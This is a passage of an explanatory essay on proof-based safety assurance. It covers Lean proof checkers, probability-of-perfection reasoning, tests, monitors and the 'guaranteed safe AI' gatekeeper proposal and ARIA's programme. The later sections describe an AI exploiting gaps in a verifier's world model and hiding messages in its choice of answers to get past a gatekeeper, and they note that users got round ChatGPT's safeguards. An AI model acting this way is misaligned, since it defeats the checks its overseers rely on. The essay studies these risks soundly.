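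De Moura defends stored proofs on other grounds. Some people had suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent the Collatz exploit. He calls this misguided, because an attacker can also alter Lean's files or memory directly. The checker has to reject bad input by itself, in a separate process, so it needs the whole proof. Storing the proof also lets anyone run it through a better checker after someone finds a bug in the old one.

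A proof system can have both a small checker and several checkers, and by October Lean was moving towards both. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes plans to simplify the official checker and announces that four others now come with Lean. They include con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved correct under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche could accept a contradiction only if set theory were itself contradictory.

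This covers the possibility that Lean's logic is inconsistent, a fault that careful programming couldn't fix. There was already reason to doubt that the logic is inconsistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner translates ordinary set theory into a logic of the same family as Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms.

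Con-leche's theorem guarantees its result only if set theory is consistent, Lean's official checker was right to accept the proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime run con-leche correctly. A soundness bug in the official checker could in principle have let a mistake through. Nobody has verified the compiler and runtime, and the attack on lean-zip exposed a memory fault in them. To reduce the reliance on them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. For a compiler bug to make both programs accept a false result, Rust would need a bug with the same effect. Because con-leche and con-ron share a method, using both protects much better against compiler bugs than against a mistake in con-leche's proof. Nanoda is more useful against such a mistake because it has a different author, although it has not been proved correct.

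As with seL4, work on an unfinished proof has turned up faults. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the effort to verify lean4lean had exposed one soundness bug. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug too, but it had not yet reached the part of the checker that handles such definitions.

A hospital engineer can use these checks without understanding them in detail. If the pump's maker hands over the exported proof, she can have someone run it through several checkers and list its axioms, probably in minutes. She would learn more from this than from asking the maker how carefully it used AI. The method may become harder to apply to the largest proofs. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. External checkers can't yet handle projects of that size, and his team is working on ways for them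 to recheck only what has changed.

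## Combining a proof with tests and a second safeguard

Regulators often set safety targets as failure rates, which a proof does not provide even if it passes every checker. The target for a failure that would bring down an airliner is about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby (2009) explains where this figure comes from in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, each kind of failure must occur no more than about once per billion flight hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

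Engineers can't show by testing that a system's failure rate is as low as one in a billion. Random tests that match real use can establish rates down to about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence. R. W. Butler and G. B. Finelli calculated that testing for a rate of one in a billion could take 114,000 years. A proof covers every run if its premises hold, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

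### The probability of perfection

In 2000 the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood suggested a way to connect proofs with failure rates. Engineers who check software very thoroughly are trying to show that it is perfect, meaning it will never fail however long people use it. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can assign it a probability. Perfection is more demanding than correctness, which only requires a program to meet its specification. For example, a pump controller could meet its specification and still give small children an overdose.

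The hospital engineer's credence in safety has been a probability of this kind all along, because "safe" has meant that the pump never gives an overdose. On a single demand (an occasion when a system has to act), the chance of failure can't be greater than the chance that the system is imperfect. That is a weak limit if she is only 90% sure of perfection. Over a long period, the same 90% is worth much more. Suppose that a system which isn't perfect fails once in 10,000 demands. Its chance of surviving 100,000 demands is then

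0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9999)^100,000 ≈ 0.9.

If she were certain that the system was imperfect, the chance would be about 0.00005. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the 90% is also a minimum for any longer period, because a perfect system survives them all.

They also suggest a more modest claim, "quasi-perfection", which means the failure rate is too small to matter in the system's lifetime. A reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, it has about a 99% chance of handling all 100 correctly.

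Rushby thinks the idea of perfection makes sense of the rules for aircraft software, which set 57 objectives for one level of assurance, 65 for the next and 66 for the highest. Regulators associate these levels with failure rates of roughly 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour. It is easier to believe that each extra check makes the software more likely to have no faults at all than that meeting one more objective makes it fail a hundred times less often.

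### How sure can an assessor be of verified software?

Rushby lists the ways a verified program might still be imperfect and suggests how much probability a careful assessor could assign to each.

| Hazard | Remedy | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers misunderstood what the system must do | The wider safety case | Left out |
| The formal statements contradict each other | Build an example that satisfies them all | Removed |
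| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | Prove things that ought to follow from them, and look for surprises | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The verification has gaps, for example between the verified design and the running code | Test the program on the real machine | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof tool accepts a false theorem | Use a small or verified checker, or several | 1 in 100,000 or less |

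Rushby had in mind small, simple programs that guard against failures in larger ones. The figures add up to 2.1 in 10,000, about twice Rushby's overall target of 1 in 10,000 for such a program.

Rushby's figures look optimistic compared with the record of verified systems. The study of Amazon's C library found about one specification error for every 28 proofs. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Rushby, because most of those errors did no harm and perfection requires only that the program never fails in a way that matters. Other people had found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none invalidated a theorem. Even so, an assessor would need a lot of evidence to justify 1 in 10,000, and Rushby later used a more cautious 1 in 100 in a worked example.

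Rushby ranks wrong formal statements as the first hazard and gaps as the second, but this order is also open to question. In the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, 11 of the 16 bugs were gaps, in the unproved code around the verified program. In 2009, Rushby put the proof tool a distant third because no false result from one was known to have been used elsewhere. For a proof that an AI system found after a long search, such a low estimate of this hazard is reasonable only if several checkers have accepted the proof.

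Rushby leaves out misunderstood requirements because they would undermine the whole system's safety case whether or not anyone had verified the software. But Rushby also calls them the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The engineer still has to count them somewhere, because a specification can allow an overdose that kills a child.

### What clean tests add

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is perfect, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 demands. It then passes 1,000 random tests. A perfect system would certainly have passed, and an imperfect one would have had a 37% chance, so her credence in perfection rises to

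0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1,000) ≈ 0.96.

After 10,000 clean tests it would be 99.9995%. But these results depend on her assumption that an imperfect system fails at least that often. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) considers the case where she doesn't know this. She might say only that she gives 90% to perfection, 5% to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 and 5% to rates in between.

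Many different sets of beliefs fit that description. Zhao uses a conservative Bayesian method, which means she updates in the usual way but starts from the set that gives the lowest credence in perfection after the tests. Here, that set puts the middle 5% on failure rates so low that no number of tests would reveal them. After 1,000 clean tests, her credence in perfection rises only to 93%, and it can never exceed 94.7% (90 divided by 95), however many more tests the system passes. If she instead gives 9% to the middle range and only 1% to rates above 1 in 1,000, a thousand clean tests raise her credence from 90% to just 90.6%.

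The worst case is rather artificial, because few people believe that a system is either perfect or almost infinitely reliable with nothing in between. Zhao suggests ruling out priors that concentrate probability on a single non-zero failure rate. Quasi-perfection also avoids the problem. The hospital doesn't care whether a pump is perfect or would fail once in a trillion demands, so it can count both as good.

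A proof adds most against rare software mistakes, which tests are least likely to catch. The newcomer's proof raised credence in safety from 60% to 92%. If an unsafe pump gives an overdose on one demand in 1,000, then 1,000 clean tests raise that credence further, to 97%. Without the proof, the same tests would raise it from 60% to only 80%. The tests have to match real use, though. Even a million tests wouldn't show whether the pump is safe when the clock is put forward or the patient is a child if none of them included those conditions.

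A failure in the final tests is far more informative than a success, because it shows that the system isn't perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, say that engineers must then replace the whole component, although they may repair faults found earlier. This is stricter than crediting a proof for every fault its authors repaired. A failure in the final tests is evidence against both the program and the methods that should have found the fault earlier.

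### Two safeguards and one multiplication

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are perfect, so its designers had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood advised on the assessment in the early 1990s and wondered whether the backup was simple enough to support a different kind of claim, that it probably had no design faults.

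The pump can have the same arrangement. Suppose its makers kept the mechanical flow limiter despite the proof, and the limiter sticks at most once in 1,000 demands. The verified controller has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Either one can prevent an overdose by itself, so the patient is in danger only if both fail:

P(overdose) = P(limiter fails and controller fails)

≤ P(limiter fails and controller is imperfect)

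= P(limiter fails) × P(controller is imperfect)

= 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

The inequality holds because a perfect controller never fails. It is cautious because it treats an imperfect controller as if it failed every time the limiter did. Without the limiter, equally cautious reasoning gives an upper limit on risk of 1 in 100, so removing the limiter because of the proof would make that limit a thousand times higher.

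The multiplication needs more justification, because engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, even if separate teams wrote them. Experiments have confirmed that some demands are harder than others and tend to make both programs fail. But whether a program is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Zhao and colleagues compare the situation to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds all the demands that might arrive, with black balls for those on which the ordinary safeguard fails. The other holds all the programs that a team might have written, with black balls for the flawed ones. Someone who knows the proportion of black balls in each urn learns nothing about the draw from the second urn by drawing a black ball from the first.

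The bound also requires that little else connects the two safeguards, since the failure of a shared part could disable both. The inequality would no longer hold if the engineer substituted "has a valid proof" for "is perfect", because a proved controller can still fail if its specification is wrong.

### When doubts about the safeguards go together

Nobody knows the exact proportions in the urns, and this uncertainty brings back dependence. If the engineer sees the limiter stick during a test, she may wonder whether its maker understood the requirements, and so become less confident in the controller too. Suppose she thinks a careful maker would have produced two safeguards that practically never fail, and a careless one would have produced a limiter that sticks twice in 1,000 demands and a controller with a 2 in 100 chance of being imperfect. If the two kinds of maker are equally likely,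 her average figures are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But her upper limit on the risk of an overdose is 2 in 100,000 (half of 4 in 100,000), twice what she gets by multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability, C, to something being wrong with both safeguards at once, and they assume that the system always fails in that case. The limit becomes roughly C plus the product. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for shared causes of failure. With the earlier numbers, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

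C soon becomes the larger part of the total. If better engineering reduced both the limiter's failure rate and the controller's chance of imperfection to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

A shared fault brought an airliner close to disaster in 2005. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although its other tanks held plenty. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. The selected computer gave correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but its signal could trigger a warning only if both computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy had therefore disabled both the controls and the backup warning.

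Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a rule that doesn't require estimating how the doubts are related. They call it "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the engineer is 95% confident that the limiter fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the controller's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, she can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million. Her doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, just as doubts about the premises of an argument do. But the rule puts no limit on the failure rate in the other 15% of cases, so a regulator who needs one overall probability still has to consider how bad those cases could be.

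### A proof and a test suite with the same mistake

Rushby recommends thorough testing even for fully verified software, partly because tests provide support independent of the proof and partly because they can expose false assumptions in it. The support is independent only if the tests and the proof don't rest on the same mistake.

Suppose somebody wrote in the pump's requirements document that a fresh 10 milligrams must be available at the start of every clock hour. A patient could then receive 10 milligrams just before three o'clock and 10 more just after. If the specification and the tests both follow the document, a proof that the program meets the specification shows that the pump allows this unsafe dose, and the tests won't catch the error. A pump that kept to 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes would fail both checks.

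In Zhao's model of proof evidence, a proof raises confidence that a program is perfect only if a perfect program is more likely than an imperfect one to meet the specification. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect. That 90% includes a 30% chance that the program is perfect but fails because the specification is too strict, which leaves a 60% chance that it is perfect and passes. If she puts the chance that it is imperfect and passes at 6.7%, a successful proof leaves her confidence at 90%, since 60 is 90% of 66.7. If that chance is higher, the proof lowers her confidence. This assumes that the proof checker never errs. Zhao admits that assessors would find it very hard to put numbers on these possibilities.

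When doubt is shared, more clean tests can also reduce confidence. Littlewood and David Wright have studied arguments with several legs using Bayesian belief nets, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other. A small example with the pump shows how this can happen.

The hospital wants a pump that gives an overdose on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The engineer has a proof and a growing number of clean test results, but she hasn't seen the specification behind them. She thinks there is a 95% chance that it limits the actual flow of the drug and a 5% chance that it limits only the flow the pump records. If it limits the actual flow, the testers measured what came out, and she is 80% confident that the pump meets the target. If it limits only the recorded flow, neither the proof nor the tests would detect a sensor that reads low, every test would pass, and she would be only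 50% confident. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that a pump that meets the target fails once in 2,000 demands and one that misses it fails once in 100.

| Clean tests | Credence that the specification concerns only recorded flow | Credence that the pump meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 79% |
| 500 | 8% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 55% |

The first 500 passes reassure the assessor because a bad pump would probably have failed at least one test if the testers were measuring the real flow. But even a pump that met the target should have failed about five times in 10,000 tests, so if all 10,000 pass, the most likely explanation is that the tests can't detect an overdose. The proof used the same specification, so she can no longer rely on it either, and she ends up less confident than before the tests began.

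The result depends on her assumption that no pump is perfect. If half of the pumps that met the target when properly specified were perfect, 10,000 clean tests might simply mean that the pump is perfect, and her credence would be 94%, only slightly below the 96% she had after 500 tests. She could also make a sensor read low on purpose and see whether the testers report an overdose, which would settle the matter in an afternoon.

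### A verified compiler in a nuclear power station

The nuclear supplier Framatome combines a proof with other checks in TELEPERM XS, a family of control systems used mainly to shut down reactors safely. The company's engineers draw each safety function as a diagram of connected blocks. One program turns the diagram into C code, and the verified compiler CompCert turns that into machine code.

The program that writes the C code has not been proved correct, so Framatome uses another program to check its output every time. As Berard and Kreckel describe, the checker reads the diagram and the C code and confirms that they contain the same blocks with the same connections. It also confirms that each block runs before any block that needs its result. The two programs share no source code, because a fault in shared code could both introduce an error and hide it. CompCert starts only if this check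 succeeds.

Berard and Kreckel write that verified translation "does not and will not obsolete" thorough validation of the complete system, and they think it unlikely that more trust in the tools will remove any of the work on the test bench. Framatome still has to run all of these tests, but its proof has made other evidence more useful. Engineers search the diagrams for errors and run simulations with them, and the results apply to a real reactor only if the machine code does what the diagram shows. The checker and CompCert's proof give engineers reason to believe that it does. They can also make it easier to justify small changes to a diagram later.

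Framatome's engineers have also used the proof to reduce how much unproved code they have to trust. The control programs copy many blocks of data, and CompCert expanded those copies into instructions in an unproved step, where Monniaux and Boulmé had found a serious bug. Berard and Kreckel describe a version that does most of this expansion in a new, proved step. On programs from a real safety system, the code for reading inputs ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast after they also sorted the signals. The new version wasn't yet part of the product in 2026.

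### Testing where the premises fail

If a proof shows that a system is safe whenever its premises hold, testing the system in situations where they hold is partly redundant. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) instead tests situations where a premise fails. In the engineer's terms, these tests estimate how much of the probability that a premise fails belongs to c, where the system is safe anyway, and how much belongs to d, where it isn't.

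One of Vin and colleagues' examples is an automatic emergency brake that estimates the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the other car is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The brake uses the middle of the three readings. They proved in Lean that if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the middle reading is too, however wrong the camera is.

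Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations. Vin and colleagues used all eight hours of testing on the other 65%, and showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance at least 94.59% of the time. Without the proof, eight hours of testing supported a lower bound of only 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall, adding the proof raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

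Vin and colleagues assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees were true and that all the pieces of evidence were independent. Their results also concern the simulated car and drone. If the simulator models wet roads inaccurately, the proof and the tests can both be misleading about a real car.

### Watching the premises while the system runs

The operators of a verified system can also check its assumptions during use. In the pump, a small program could compare the flow sensor's reading with the change in the drug bag's weight and stop the pump if the two don't match. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) works out how much confidence in safety such monitors can justify.

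Each of their monitors estimates the probability that one assumption holds, based on what the system has observed so far. Another calculation combines these estimates into a probability, p, that all the assumptions hold. If the combined probability is never too high by more than e, then when it is p, the assumptions hold at least p − e of the time. The proof guarantees safety whenever they hold, so the system is also safe at least p − e of the time. For example, a combined probability of 95% that is too high by at most 3 percentage points supports 92% confidence in safety. The engineer doesn't need to know how often the system is safe when the assumptions fail, because any safe cases there can only raise the total.

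She does need to know more if she wants the monitor to avoid false alarms. A system often stays safe when an assumption fails, and the monitor's figure is then too low. Ruchkin and colleagues show that the average error, counting both overestimates and underestimates, is at most the sum of three quantities: the monitor's own average error, the chance that the real system is safe when it behaves in ways the model leaves out, and the chance that the model is safe when the assumptions fail.

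The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their figures, so that 95% and 90% give 85.5%. This is correct if the monitors are accurate and the assumptions are independent. Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee under less demanding conditions. Even if each monitor is perfectly accurate, a combined reading of 95% guarantees only about 90% (95% squared), and a reading of 50% guarantees only 25%. The result can be worse if one cause breaks both assumptions, such as a power cut that affects the pump's sensor and its clock.

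The method was tested on a simulated car that had to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline, both steered by neural networks. For the car, the combined monitor's estimate of the chance of safety was wrong by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 29 and 24 for the two monitors separately. For the underwater vehicle, it was wrong by 11 points on average, barely an improvement on the better of its two monitors. In both tests, its worst overestimate was about 18 points. A monitor with errors this large could warn a nurse to check the pump, but it shouldn't be a patient's only protection.

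A monitor can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked their main instrument displays. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, since an airliner shouldn't roll that fast, but this one really was. The monitor worked as its designers specified, so proving it correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong design, because it had no readings that could reliably distinguish bad data from a real emergency.

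## Proofs of safety for AI systems

Nobody can write down most of what a language model must and mustn't do, as the makers of a pump controller can, because the model might produce a poem, a business plan or a computer virus in response to the next request. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes that the developers of powerful AI should have to give quantitative guarantees of its safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

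Some researchers doubt that testing alone can guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. These researchers also point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% a decade only after they had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

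### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The verifier can act as a gatekeeper that checks each action the AI proposes and blocks any without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to analyse the AI itself.

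Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose how much of a drug a pump gives a patient at the start of each hour. More than 25 milligrams in the body at once is dangerous. According to the world model, every patient eliminates between 10% and 40% of the drug each hour. A patient who gets D milligrams and eliminates a fraction k of the drug each hour never has more than D/k milligrams in the body. The verifier uses the slowest elimination rate, 10%, so it approves any hourly dose up to 2.5 milligrams (2.5 divided by 0.1 is 25). The approval doesn't depend on how fast this particular patient eliminates the drug within that range, or on why the AI chose the dose.

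The guarantee fails for a patient with damaged kidneys who eliminates only 5% of the drug an hour, because 2.5 milligrams an hour can build up to 50 milligrams. The hospital could widen the range to include such patients, which would turn part of the uncovered risk into covered risk, but it would have to halve the maximum dose for everyone. A patient who eliminates 40% an hour would then never have more than about 3 milligrams in the body, which might be too little to relieve pain.

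Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A weak world model is a simulator that was learned from data and that nobody can inspect. A stronger one has been checked in full by human experts, and a stronger one still comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. An excellent verifier used with an unreliable world model would still give an unreliable guarantee.

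### How the premises differ from a compiler's

CompCert's premises concern a programming language and a processor, which people designed and documented. The world model of a guaranteed safe AI must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters for safety. If the AI advises people, these effects include what those people do next.

The specification is harder to write too. A compiler must preserve a program's behaviour, and its developers can say exactly what that means. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the world. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI that pursues the substitute may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted.

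An AI system may also search for plans that the verifier wrongly approves, whereas a compiler doesn't search for programs that it would mistranslate. Suppose the hospital's AI can recommend other medicines, and it learns that patients report less pain when they take one that slows the elimination of the first drug. The world model omits this interaction, so the verifier approves giving both drugs. The AI has fitted its plan to a gap in the premises, much as engineers sometimes fit their premises to a proof, and it needn't have intended any harm.

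This search also complicates the way Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step lasts a minute and ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is at least 87% after a day but only 36% after a week. These are lower bounds because they assume that every error in the model causes a disaster. But measuring ε by comparing the model with ordinary hospital records would underestimate it for an AI that seeks out unusual situations.

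### Is the world too complicated to model?

Critics of the proposal argue that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, and that no set of rules describes the physical and social world completely enough to support strong guarantees about it. To prove that a new virus is harmless, they say, somebody would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill more than a thousand laptops.

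Misinformation might be even harder to model. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody reposts it out of context, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include.

The critics also cite the Perseverance rover as an example of what proofs do achieve. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed it on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. So for a typical mission, proofs about software can address at most 10 of the 50 percentage points of risk. A perfect proof about the software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to 44%, or to 40% if the engineers repaired every fault they found along the way.

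Supporters reply that the model behind a guarantee can be inexact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. The dose example does this by using a range of elimination rates. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly. The model would list things a person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever of them the person does.

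For viruses, supporters suggest checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, which would be easier than simulating a patient's whole body for years. But the test would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells. It would also leave much of the risk uncovered, since a toxin that destroys cells from outside would pass, and so would a virus that kills wheat.

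Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had earlier proposed DNA-making machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Critics took this to require a proof about which DNA is safe for humans. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He also argues more generally that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible.

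A list of permitted sequences changes which risks the proof covers. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that somebody uses its machine to make a pathogen at 10%, with 7 percentage points from attacks on the machine's software, 1 from mistakes in the list and 2 from people tampering with the hardware. The proof would rule out the software attacks and cut the risk to about 3%. The biologists' judgement about which sequences are safe becomes a premise, and the laboratory would have to ask the board's permission before making anything new.

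Supporters would add monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs and switch to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. In one such design, the verifier proves before each step that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. This works well for the pump if stopping the drug is always safe. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its backup would have to be able to land it.

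The guarantee was always conditional, and the monitors check whether its conditions hold. So I don't think it's fair to call the monitors a concession, as some critics do on the grounds that a real guarantee wouldn't need them. But "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system whose safety depends partly on a monitor detecting problems in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't quite follow for the kind of model they need, because an AI with a dangerous plan has to predict what will happen along one path, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm along every path. The AI's model might also be one that no human could check.

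They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A company that relies on tests also assumes that its users will behave like its testers, but it may never write this assumption down.

The critics also doubted that AI would speed up this work soon enough to matter. They expected it to help with proofs but not much with models and specifications. AI has since helped with proofs far more than most people expected, and a verifier that would once have needed years of expert labour may now take little work. Progress on specifications is less clear, because a mistake in a program can still mislead an AI model that writes the program's specification.

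### Proof or threat modelling

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues against proofs of safety for AI systems in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One of his arguments is that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the real system. This is a good reason not to attempt a proof about the inside of a language model, but it doesn't count against a gatekeeper, which checks only what the model produces.

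Hatfield-Dodds's main objection applies to gatekeepers. A developer who proves that an AI is safe relative to a world model must still convince people that the model matches the world, so the difficulty has only "moved around". Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

The better use of time depends on where the risk lies. Suppose a company is about to release a firewall written by AI and a chatbot that gives personal advice, and it estimates a 35% chance of serious harm from each. Most of the firewall's risk comes from mistakes in its code, while most of the chatbot's comes from effects on people that no available model describes.

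| | Firewall | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Covered risk | 30% | 2% |
| Uncovered risk | 5% | 33% |
| Total risk | 35% | 35% |
| Risk after a proof | 7% | 34% |
| Risk after threat modelling that halves the uncovered risk | 32.5% | 18.5% |

I invented these figures, but I think they explain much of the disagreement. Supporters tend to think of products like the firewall when they argue that guarantees are feasible. They concede that natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, and they recommend the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Critics complain that the same supporters argue that the approach is important by pointing to the dangers of general-purpose AI, where the risk not covered by a proof is largest.

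Supporters reply that they would confine a dangerous AI behind a gatekeeper and let out only answers to well-defined problems. Because the AI might hide a message in its choice between several correct answers, they would also require a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then communicate at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. But most of what people want from AI isn't a problem with a single provable answer. Hatfield-Dodds also expects that people will soon turn any AI built purely as a tool into one that acts for itself, by asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer automatically.

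### What ARIA is trying to prove

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Nine British teams received money in April 2025 to work on such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

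ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that set aside £18 million for an organisation to train AI to write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She now wants the programme to make society more resilient to AI by helping AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

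The change moves the programme towards problems where a proof covers more of the risk, though that may still be less than half. ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves attackers tricking people or tampering with suppliers' products. Even if every program had a perfect proof, attackers could still email a hospital's staff asking for their passwords, and would presumably do so more often.

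ARIA acknowledges in the call that the specification, the model of the attacker or the trusted base could be wrong, so it plans to pay a separate team to attack each verified system. The builders will have six weeks to write and verify a system, and the attackers will then have a week to try to break it. The builders will spend another week studying the results and choosing a harder target. This is a sensible way to look for risks that the proof doesn't cover, though real attackers can take much longer than a week.

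No results from these exercises were available by mid-November 2026. ARIA was still inviting applications from builders on its *Safeguarded AI* page and said it would announce the successful teams in the coming months. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The other work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which it intends to lead to a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and proofs. According to the programme's page, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. These models aren't a proof, though somebody could use them in one.

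### What people have proved, and about which systems

Several different achievements can sound like proofs that an AI system is safe. These are some of the clearest examples.

| System | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A piloted helicopter in a US defence programme | Software components such as seL4 | The flight itself. The verified components aren't AI |
| lean-zip, a compression program by ten AI agents | Compressing and decompressing data returns the original | Lean's runtime and the code that reads archive headers |
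| Short programs by AI models in the vericoding benchmark | Each program meets its formal specification | Whether the specification says what people meant |
| A car's automatic emergency brake | If the radar and laser are accurate, so is the middle of three distance readings | Whether the car keeps its distance, which the researchers tested in simulation |
| A car and an underwater vehicle steered by neural networks | Safety in a mathematical model, under stated assumptions | How real vehicles behave |

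The helicopter is the most realistic of these, and its verified software withstood an attack by a team of experts. The vericoding benchmark is the broadest, with 12,504 specifications. ARIA reports that in 2025 general-purpose AI models could write verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Given the progress since then, current models would probably do much better.

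The proofs for the helicopter, lean-zip and the benchmark are about ordinary software, and AI's only role, if it has one, is writing that software. The proofs for the two vehicles come closest to being about an AI system's own behaviour, but the vehicles' neural networks have a narrow task in a simple simulated world. None of the five proofs shows that a language model will behave safely when it talks to people or acts on their behalf.

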